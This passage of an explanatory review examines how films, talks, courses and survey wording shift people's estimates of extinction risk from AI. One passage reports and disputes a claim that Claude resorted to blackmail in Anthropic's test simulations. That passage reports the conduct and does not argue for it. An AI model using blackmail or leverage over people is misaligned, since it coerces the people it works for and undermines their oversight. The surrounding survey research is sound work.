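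A few people may have produced some of the larger average increases. The Observatory found that the mean rose by eight or nine points for CNN and for the Fox News video, but the median rose relatively little. In a group of 50, eight people who each raised their estimate by 50 points would raise the mean by eight points. The Observatory suggests that the people whose estimates rose most may be those who trust the channel, but it did not establish this.

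People had also become more familiar with the subject between the two studies. Before seeing anything, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 named AI among three events that could cause human extinction, compared with 12.3% in April 2023. In a later survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, 24% of Americans did. Many viewers today have already heard that AI could cause extinction, so a video from 2022 may have less effect now than the early results suggest.

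### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc* reaches cinema audiences, as *The Day After Tomorrow* did, but its warnings come from real people, as in the Observatory's videos.

In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview from October, the film's director, Daniel Roher, said he was "really scared" and was struggling to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life. Tristan Harris argued that the race to build AI will change once people are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival. On this view, fear could help companies and countries cooperate, whether or not it changes how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is.

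The film ends with a call to action from Harris and a code that viewers can scan to reach a website. The code addresses a complaint from some of Lowe's viewers, who said *The Day After Tomorrow* made them want to do something but didn't tell them what. Researchers could also use the code to measure behaviour if the website's owners recorded how many people visited and what they did there.

In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, published in Techdirt, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that the film misleads its audience by presenting extreme pessimists as if they were ordinary experts and by beginning with the worst predictions. She also objects that Harris appears to stand between the two camps, although his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Other reviewers thought Roher was too gentle with everyone,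 and one said the first half resembled an overlong advertisement for the technology.

Weiss-Blatt disputes three factual claims in the film. The one most relevant to catastrophe is an interviewee's claim that Claude learned on its own to commit blackmail in Anthropic's simulations. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got this result. If so, the result doesn't show that Claude would often blackmail people in ordinary use, but it can still show that the model is capable of blackmail.

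Another interviewee says that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false because laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection already apply to AI. But those laws mostly cover how companies use AI, and the interviewee was talking about its development. The third claim, that data centres could leave people without drinking water, has little to do with losing control of AI.

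These disputes affect how to interpret any change in viewers' beliefs. If a viewer raises her p(doom) because she wrongly thinks AI models blackmail people all the time, the film has misinformed her. To detect this, researchers would have to ask her what she now believes about the experiment as well as what her p(doom) is.

Reviews and interviews can't show how the film affects its audience, and surveying people who chose to buy a ticket would have the same problem as the American studies of *The Day After Tomorrow*. Researchers could instead recruit a large group of people willing to see the film, give free tickets to a random half, and survey everyone a month later. Some people wouldn't use their tickets and others would buy their own, but researchers could correct for this by comparing everyone who was given a ticket with everyone who wasn't, then adjusting for the share of each group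 that saw the film.

### How long the effects last

Few of these researchers tested how long the effects of a film or video last. Otto says, based on earlier research, that about half of such effects tend to last, but the Observatory's own study did not follow up with participants.

People seem to retain what they learn or can picture longer than their sense of urgency. The students in the experiment by Appel and colleagues had almost as clear an idea of robots after two weeks as on the first day. By contrast, the viewers who met Lowe and colleagues a month after seeing *The Day After Tomorrow* said their concern had soon given way to daily life. One had started recycling more, but still expected this concern to fade until something else brought the environment to mind. These 11 people had agreed to come and talk about the film, so they may have been more interested in it than most.

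Public attention also fades quickly. Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz counted visits to six websites about global warming around the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*. Leiserowitz reports that interest was higher than usual from 10 days before the release until 19 days after. The rise began before the public could see the film, so trailers and news coverage must have caused part of it. This fits the finding that *The Day After* affected people who had not watched it.

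A few viewers may change for much longer. Six months after *The Day After* aired, the *New York Times* reported on discussions with high school students about its effects. One said nuclear weapons would be a major factor in how he voted that autumn, and the film probably had something to do with it. Another said he and his friends had talked about the film for a few days and then lost interest. Both were guessing in hindsight at the film's influence, which people often judge badly.

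Fiction may become more persuasive with time. Appel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the effects of fictional stories on beliefs grew after people had finished reading, possibly because readers remember a claim but forget that it came from a story. If films work the same way, viewers who at first dismiss a robot uprising as fantasy might take the idea more seriously a few weeks later, and a survey taken right after the film would not detect the change.

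News about AI may keep reminding viewers of what they saw in a film. Democracy Now! noted that several AI-driven hacks and other incidents occurred in the months after *The AI Doc* came out. A viewer who was still worried in October might have been worried because of the film, these incidents, or both. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to track worry over the same months among people who never saw the film.

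## Talks, courses and the influence of the teacher

Unlike a film, a speaker can listen to people's doubts and may have good replies. A teacher may also choose the readings, lead the discussion and grade the essays, which gives her more ways to influence students. If a student's p(doom) rises during a course, the arguments may have convinced him, or he may have picked up the teacher's opinion.

### The Harvard book event

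The most detailed evidence about a talk comes from Kestin and Soares, who surveyed the audience before and after their own event at Harvard. Soares gave the talk, and Kestin then moderated the conversation, using counterarguments collected beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. Soares had a clear interest in a large effect because the event was about his book.

Both surveys were completed by 89 people, while 40 answered only the first and 24 only the second. If some of those 40 left because the talk bored or annoyed them, the 89 would seem more persuadable than the audience as a whole.

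Respondents picked from seven ranges, so Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one, and 54 did not change their answer. The increase was statistically significant, but the study had no comparison group.

People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

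| Familiarity before the event | People | Rose | Unchanged | Fell | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts benefited more from the counterarguments. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to make safe than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and may understand human values better. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, and Kestin and Soares call the finding tentative. The other eight may already have heard the counterarguments.

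Learning would explain the pattern among newcomers, since they had the most to learn. The availability heuristic would also explain it, because newcomers had presumably spent the least time picturing an AI catastrophe. So would social pressure, because people without a settled view have less reason to resist the speaker's. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds may have decided that they must have known very little before, which would exaggerate the pattern.

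Before the event, familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates. Afterwards, people who had known less tended to give higher estimates. The groups should not have moved apart if newcomers were catching up with what better-informed people already knew. Newcomers may have given higher estimates because they had heard the case from one of its most pessimistic advocates and had not yet come across much of the other side.

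### Does higher confidence show learning?

People also became surer of their answers. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most, by 0.80 points, among those with a little familiarity. People whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence (a correlation of 0.29), which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs.

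It does suggest that the event didn't leave people more confused. But persuasion also makes people more confident. Someone won over by a fluent speaker with a bad argument would leave with a higher estimate and feel surer of it. Just assuming for a while that a claim is true can have this effect, according to the 1991 review of experiments on imagination and explanation. And learning can make people less confident. A newcomer who finds out that prominent researchers put the risk anywhere from almost zero to 99% has learned something important, which should probably make her less sure of her own number.

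The answer options may also have produced some of the correlation. The middle range was labeled "roughly a coin flip", which is a natural choice for someone who has no idea. Anyone who moves from that range to a higher one will probably report more confidence, whether an argument or the speaker's manner persuaded her.

Researchers could test learning better by asking each person to write down the speaker's main argument and the best objection to it, then checking whether people who did this well had changed their estimates more than people who did it badly. They could also have the same speaker give a second audience an equally polished talk with a serious gap in the argument. If estimates rose just as much, the reasoning probably contributed little to the rise.

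### Three classrooms

In *AGI threat persuasion study*, Geoff Anders (2011) describes teaching two undergraduate classes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, for three sessions each. Anders used "rational and non-rational methods" to try to bring students as close as possible to believing that AGI would soon cause human extinction. Afterwards, students said AGI would have a larger and worse impact than they had said before, and the change was statistically significant.

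Readers on an online forum criticized the study. In *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, one commenter wrote that a competent teacher who believed in a threat and required attendance could raise students' fear of almost anything. Others complained that Anders quoted *The Terminator*, invited no expert who disagreed and gave students no time outside class to think of counterarguments. Anders replied that the study was meant to test a method of persuasion, not to show how students respond to balanced evidence.

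One commenter proposed teaching another class that aliens were about to invade. If those students became just as worried, the result would suggest that Anders was a persuasive teacher, but it wouldn't show whether the argument about AI was any good.

Other teachers have had less success, or weren't trying to persuade. An instructor at an American public university who writes as dvd gave students readings and lectures on AI risk in 2026. Most of the students still rejected the idea that an AI could turn against people. They found the paperclip maximiser an interesting parable, but thought that a machine clever enough to take iron from people's blood would understand that nobody had asked for that. Some suspected that companies talk about rogue AI to draw attention away from job losses. A second instructor replied that many students found *AI 2027* unbelievable, though some accepted the arguments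 for existential risk.

Many of these students raised their hands when dvd asked whether they expected to starve because of AI's effects on the economy. They had heard about two kinds of disaster and believed in the one closer to their own lives, much as respondents in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test preferred messages about jobs. But the account is a teacher's impression of written work and discussion, and the students who spoke up may not have been typical.

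At the University of Chicago, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans teach a course on the end of the world. The syllabus, *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024), lists *The Day After* for the week on nuclear war, *The Day After Tomorrow* for the week on the environment, and *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* for the week on AI. Geoffrey Hinton was the guest speaker for the AI week. Rivka Galchen, who reported on the course for *The New Yorker*, describes him as cheerful and apparently certain that things would go terribly wrong. When asked about safeguards, Hinton told the students to be 76, his own age, and they laughed.

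All three required readings for the AI week were by people who take the danger seriously. One was an article by Stuart Russell whose title says that experts who dismiss superintelligent AI are wrong. Holz and Evans assigned more hopeful writing about the climate for another week, so students may have got a more balanced picture of climate risk than of AI risk.

One student, Audrey Scott, told the University of Chicago that nuclear war was the most pressing danger, while Holz was most worried about disinformation at the time. Holz's answer to the question in the course's title varied. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, Holz and Evans had no particular answer in mind when they planned the first version, which they taught in 2021. Nobody seems to have published a survey of what their students believed before and after the course.

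### Why students who take AI classes may differ

Surveys of students give better numbers, but they cannot easily show what effect a class had. In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked students whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of the 273 students agreed. The 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree than the 175 who had not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005).

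The class may have convinced them, but students who already think AI is powerful and dangerous also have more reason to take it. Suppose 80 of 200 students agree with the statement before anyone takes a class, and half of those 80 enrol, compared with a quarter of the other 120. The class then has 70 students, of whom 40 (57%) agree. Among the 130 who didn't enrol, 40 (31%) agree. There is a 26-point gap before any teaching begins.

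A third factor could also lead students both to take an AI class and to hold the belief. A computer science student is more likely to take an AI class and to have friends who argue about extinction. Students interested in technology were more likely to answer the survey, and two of its four authors belonged to a student group on AI safety. Hirabayashi and colleagues did not ask what the classes covered, and many technical courses may never mention extinction.

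Harvard's first course on AI safety, in autumn 2025, shows how strong this selection can be. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, reports that 274 people filled in an interest form. The teachers chose among them partly by interest and partly by a first assignment, replicating a published experiment on AI misbehaviour. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote up the first week, were all interested in the subject before the course began, and Chooi was already helping to run the AI safety student group. In feedback to the teachers, some students said their general view had not changed much but they felt better informed.

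Audiences at public events are self-selected too. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents at the book event agreed with a statement about extinction. About 40% of the Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement two years earlier. The talk can't have caused this gap, though news about AI in the meantime may explain some of it.

Surveys of experts have the same weakness, which is that people who are already worried have more reason to read the research. In Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 15% of experts who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people, agreed that humans can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come from not knowing the research. Reading it may change minds, but the sample included safety researchers,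 who study such problems for a living.

*Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (Ovi, Fierro and Smith, 2025) reports a September 2024 survey in which 664 students at the Colorado School of Mines gave an average p(doom) of 46.7%, with many answers clustered around 21% and around 61%. The estimates did not differ significantly between groups of departments. If AI classes strongly raised estimates of the risk, students in computing departments should have given higher ones. However, the survey did not ask who had taken an AI class, and computer science was grouped with electrical engineering and mathematics.

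Where students live may affect their views of AI risk more than what they study. In *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, students ranked AI with the wrong goals as the least likely cause of human extinction, below natural disasters and climate change. They weren't asked for a p(doom), though, and might still have given a high one.

### How a teacher can shift answers

A teacher can influence students before the first class by choosing what they read and whom they hear. Boaz Barak, who taught the Harvard safety course, also works part-time at OpenAI, which *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) acknowledges as a potential conflict of interest. Barak could get speakers from OpenAI more easily, but also booked several from other companies and independent research groups. For the first week, the course paired *AI 2027* with an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash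 Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology like electricity. A student who read only one of the two would have started the course with a very different view of AI.

Teachers can also reveal an opinion without stating it. In the slides for *Lecture 12 Existential Threats* (University of California San Diego, 2025), Yu-Xiang Wang tells students that they should hear both sides. But the heading for the first part is "(Over)reactions to AI boom", and a later slide compares worry about extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God. Students could reasonably guess that Wang had doubts about the risk.

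Authority matters when students can't judge a claim for themselves. The students taught by dvd accepted the distinction between AI that does a single task and AI that does many because "the guy who grades the exam says so". They also doubted that AI was improving quickly, partly because other professors kept telling them it was unreliable. Students usually have several teachers, who may disagree. But the same students felt free to reject what they heard about rogue AI, so they were not simply repeating their instructor's views.

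Who presents the counterarguments may matter as much as how many there are. Wang had a student present the case for doom and asked the rest of the class whether they agreed. This gave the pessimists a hearing, but a professor would probably have carried more weight. At the Harvard book event, the pessimist had written the book. Viscusi's results suggest that even equal time would favour the alarming side. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, students asked for more chances to challenge guest speakers and contested claims.

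Grades give students a reason to say what they think the teacher wants to hear. *What's your p(doom)?* (Choi, 2025) describes an assignment at the University of Southern California in which students calculate and justify their own probability of doom, where doom can include social, environmental, political or economic collapse. Having to give reasons may make them think harder. But a student who can tell that her teacher is worried may find 40% a safer answer than 1%, and after defending it for several pages she may come to believe it. A teacher could reduce this pressure by grading only the reasoning, or by asking each student to defend both a high and a low figure.

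Course evaluations can push students towards reassurance. *The World of AI* (2025) describes a course for first-year engineers with a closing survey that asked how effectively the course had helped overcome fears of losing jobs to AI. The question was worded as if students were afraid and the course was supposed to help. A student who had become more afraid, perhaps with good reason, would have had trouble saying so.

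In a discussion, students are influenced by one another as well as by the teacher. When dvd asks for a show of hands on starvation, a student can see what her friends think before deciding whether to raise her own. Anders wanted students to come up with the dangers themselves, and kept asking how an AI would carry them out. This may be more persuasive than a lecture, because a student is less likely to distrust an idea she thinks is her own, and working out how a catastrophe could happen makes it easier to picture. Students may also hold back, and some in the Harvard course felt that recording the sessions discouraged frank discussion.

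### An experiment on the teacher's introduction

No published experiment seems to have tested how a teacher's framing of AI risk affects students' beliefs about it. *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025) cites research showing that teachers' framing can strongly affect students' behaviour and experience, but that research is about learning, not beliefs about catastrophe. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), researchers asked students how excited and concerned they were about generative AI before and after an exercise in imagining the harms of an invented product. The researchers compared versions of the exercise but did not vary what the teacher said about it.

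A direct test would be fairly simple. Students could all watch *The AI Doc* on their own laptops, after a two-minute recorded introduction by their usual teacher. Each student would be randomly assigned one of three versions of the introduction. In the alarmed version, the teacher says that the danger is real and that it keeps them awake at night. In the neutral version, the teacher says only who made the film and what it is about. In the sceptical version, the teacher says, "I find such fears exaggerated." No version should contain facts about AI that the others leave out, or the experiment would test information as well as framing. For the same reason, it would be better if the sceptical teacher did not say that many experts find such fears exaggerated.

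A fourth group could watch an unrelated film, to show whether *The AI Doc* itself changed anyone's estimate.

About three weeks later, someone with no role in grading would send an anonymous survey. It would ask students for the percentage chance of human extinction from AI by a given date, with separate questions about worry, priorities and policies. If the alarmed introduction raised estimates in a signed questionnaire straight after the film but not in the later survey, students were probably being polite or the effect had worn off. Giving half of each group a signed survey and half an anonymous one, at the same time, would help distinguish these explanations.

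The survey should also ask students what they think their teacher believes. If students who saw the alarmed version give higher estimates even when they can't remember the teacher's view, the introduction may have changed how they watched the film. If only those who remember it give higher estimates, deference to the teacher is a more likely explanation, though attentive students may differ from the rest in other ways.

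If students' estimates varied as much as those at the Colorado School of Mines, the experiment would need about 490 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two introductions. The four groups together would need nearly 2,000 students, so researchers would have to recruit from several universities. If friends in different groups discussed their introductions, the differences between groups would shrink.

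Teachers may also object to recording opinions they don't hold. Researchers would have to tell students afterwards that the introductions were scripted, and could then show them all three.

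## How question wording changes the estimates people give

A researcher has to ask people for their p(doom) to find out whether a film or a teacher changed it, and the form of the question can change the answer far more than any film, text or talk described so far. In one survey, the same people gave two sets of estimates that differed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Percentages and "1 in X" chances

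The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Bridget Williams, who co-wrote an analysis of the tournament, says they were largely from Britain and the United States.

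The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds and asked them to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Size of the drop |
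|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show which answer is closer to what people believe.

Asking for a percentage may push estimates up. People mostly see percentages used for ordinary events, such as rain or an election result, and may look for a small number between 1 and 100 even if they think extinction is almost impossible. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. He recalls her telling a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction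 at about 15%.

Small risks are also awkward to write as percentages. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It adds that people tend to see a "5%" risk as smaller than a "1 in 20" risk. Someone who wants to express a slight worry might therefore choose a higher number when answering in percentages. But that research concerns how people read numbers rather than how they produce them, and the difference in how people see 5% and 1 in 20 seems far too small to explain a 600,000-fold drop.

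The other possibility is that the rare examples pulled answers down. A person who has just read about lightning and future presidents may conclude that the researchers expect a very large X. When Karger's team removed the rarest examples in a later survey, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger says they may be bad at judging small probabilities or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In that case, people who answer "1 in 30 million" have the same vague feeling as people who answer "2%", and neither answer is a careful estimate. Taken literally, "1 in 30 million" means that AI is a third as likely to cause extinction by 2100 as a random baby is to become president.

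Examples don't always lower estimates, though. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true chance of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, and researchers can check it against records of sting deaths, but they have no comparable record for AI.

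A better experiment would randomly assign people to give a percentage or a "1 in X" chance, with or without examples. It could also test the "1 in X" format with only common events as examples, such as a die landing on five. If estimates stayed high, the examples of rare events probably caused most of the drop.

People's relative judgements changed much less than the probabilities they gave. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. This suggests that people may have a steadier sense of how AI compares with other dangers than of how likely any of them is, although a ratio of medians does not show any individual's view.

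The response format also affects how large a film's effect appears. Suppose a film doubles everyone's estimate. A survey using percentages might record a rise from 2% to 4%, a change of two percentage points. A survey using odds might record a rise from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 15 million, which is negligible in percentage points.

### What AI researchers answered

The graduates' 2% estimate for AI was between the medians of the superforecasters (0.38%) and the AI experts (3%). Neither the superforecasters nor the experts had answered in the "1 in X" format when Karger gave the interview, so their estimates might also have been lower in that format. But they had thought about the subject for much longer than the graduates, so the wording may influence them less.

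The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of a question that asked for a percentage. All three asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline.

| Stated cause and deadline | Researchers | Median | Mean |
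|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked about AI advances in general. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Support theory can explain the mistake, since only the question about loss of control named a specific route to catastrophe.

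The mean was lower on an earlier question in the survey, though the median was still 5%. Researchers had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 9% to extremely bad outcomes "(e.g. human extinction)". This average should have been higher than those on the later questions, because the category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment and the researchers were already assuming very capable AI. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have restrained people who would otherwise have given high estimates.

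Katja Grace, who has led the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that researchers who answer 5% could mean something like 0.0001%, but she thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave much higher answers, which are hard to explain as attempts to express tiny numbers. Grace adds that the huge drop in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey has been seen only once. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI give similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest.

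The argument about whole numbers works only if people have a number in mind and round it. Someone with only a vague sense that extinction is "very unlikely but possible" might pick 5% because it sounds low, much as Khan picked 15%. The other high answers are harder to dismiss. The middle half of the answers to the first wording spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the researchers gave 19% or more. The evidence from researchers who have thought about the subject is weaker, because people worried about AI have more reason to think about it.

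Grace describes the median of at least 5% as robust to changes in wording. That is true of the wordings AI Impacts tried, but they were all fairly similar and asked for percentages. On other subjects, the researchers surveyed were very sensitive to wording. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when they were asked when machines could do every *task* better than people, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every *occupation*.

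These answers are also getting old. The survey took place in autumn 2023, although Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published it in a journal two years later. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but doesn't seem to have published the results. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still compares 241 AI models' answers to the first of the three questions with the answers from 2023.

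### Conditions, deadlines and ranges

Kestin and Soares adapted the same question for their Harvard audience, whose median estimate before the talk was about ten times the researchers' 5%. Their version included the condition that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", which rules out futures in which governments step in. But the audience was also self-selected and answered more than two years later, so the comparison can't show how much the condition affected the estimates.

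In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave estimates for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The table shows the experts' median estimates from May and June 2026.

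| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The estimate for 2100 was five times as high when respondents assumed rapid progress. An expert could therefore say 2% in one interview and 10% in the next without changing her mind, if the interviewers asked about different rates of progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique of an earlier survey of this panel, cites the 750,000-fold drop among the graduates as a reason to look closely at how the institute words its questions. The same caution applies here, although both estimates were percentages, so a switch to "1 in X" can't explain the fivefold difference.

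Deadlines had a large effect on this panel too, but a 100-year limit barely affected the AI researchers' answers. They may have expected nearly all of the risk to come within a century. It may also have mattered that each researcher saw only one deadline, while the panel gave estimates for several dates, which reminded them that a longer period allows more time for things to go wrong. Deadlines also affected the public's answers in a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey that asked for words instead of numbers. 66% of respondents said extinction from AI was "not at all likely" within ten years, but only 46% said so for the next 50 years.

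*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several public estimates from AI researchers, with different conditions and deadlines. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

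Williams sounds the most pessimistic, but his overall estimate depends on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is. Suppose he sees a 40% chance that neither happens and puts the risk at 10% if either does. His overall estimate would then be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%. The 40% and 10% are invented, but they show how someone can give a figure of 70% and still expect humanity to survive.

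Offering ranges instead of a blank space can also change people's answers. The lowest range offered at Harvard was "under 5%", so someone who believed the chance was one in a million had to tick the same box as someone who believed it was 4%. If some people choose the lowest number available, as Karger found, splitting that range into several smaller ones could lower the average. A blank space avoids this problem but leaves people to decide what counts as a low number.

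The wording used for the outcome may also affect people's estimates. Grace acknowledges that the phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" makes it unclear how much of the 5% estimate refers to literal extinction. "Extinction" may also bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. Some researchers mentioned other dangers in their written comments.

No published experiment seems to have compared asking whether humanity will "go extinct" with asking whether it will "be wiped out". "Go extinct" could describe a slow fall in births, while "be wiped out" suggests a sudden attack. The more violent phrase might raise estimates by making an attack easier to picture, or lower them by making people forget slower routes to extinction. An experiment that changed only those words could test this.

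### What the public said in autumn 2026

The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to name three possible causes of extinction, so that the question doesn't suggest AI to them. The share of Americans who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With 300 respondents, the latest figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the rise since 2022 is much too large to be due to chance.

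The Observatory calls this a rough measure and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. Some participants didn't take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves. A person can also think AI is quite likely to cause extinction but leave it out because three other dangers seem likelier. Asking for a probability instead can produce an opinion that the person didn't have before. When the Observatory did this, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk.

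Polls that mention the danger get much higher figures. In early September 2026, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hubinger and others also gave warnings. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

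Together these groups make up 63%, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounds to about two-thirds. People use "moderate risk" for very different probabilities, so the figure doesn't mean that most Americans expect to die. Someone might reasonably call a 2% chance of extinction a moderate risk, since few people would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing.

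One person could easily give all of the answers below, even though results from different polls can look contradictory. She might think there is a 3% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and consider nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change more dangerous.

| Subject of the question | Her answer | What respondents said |
|---|---|---|
| Three events that could cause extinction | Nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change | 24% named AI (Existential Risk Observatory) |
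| Risk that AI destroys humanity | Moderate | 63% said moderate or higher (*Politico*) |
| Concern about a threat to human survival | Concerned | 73% were concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| Percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | The median was 15% (Rethink Priorities, 2023) |

The most common answer in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll was about 1%, so a journalist could also have reported that Americans typically put the risk at 1%. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, graduates gave a median of only 2% for the same event and deadline, also answering in percentages. They were more educated than the general public and also estimated extinction from all causes, which may have kept their answers for AI low. Public discussion of AI also grew a great deal between the two surveys.

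Small differences in wording also affect what people seem to want done. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% called it bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. A reporter who treated "slow", "pause" and "stop" as interchangeable could use polls from the same week to support very different stories.

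These polls don't clearly show whether the September warnings changed anyone's mind. *Politico*'s poll came after them, and a single poll can't show a change. Reuters/Ipsos asked one of its questions in both August and September, and the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39%. With 1,277 respondents in the September poll, that rise could easily be chance, and someone who blames AI for lost jobs would count as negative too. Most respondents (69%) had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so the small change isn't because nobody had heard about the debate.

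YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If vivid films and news stories had caused the rise by making a catastrophe easier to picture, conservatives should have become more concerned too, unless they saw less of this material or distrusted it. Liberals may instead be following politicians they trust, or may have come to distrust AI companies for other reasons.

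### Should a question supply context?

Two political scientists have disagreed about how to survey people on a technology unfamiliar to them. In 2013, Charli Carpenter, who later worked with Young on the science fiction experiment, asked 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets, and 55% opposed them. Michael Horowitz objected in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that such surveys had asked about the weapons without context.

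Horowitz ran two experiments that varied the context in which people judged autonomous weapons. People were more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them too, and much more willing to use them when doing so would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on the situation, and that researchers should make only modest claims about what the public thinks of new technologies.

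The disagreement matters legally because campaigners for a ban appeal to the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". Their argument is stronger if most people oppose the weapons in all circumstances than if most would accept them to save soldiers.

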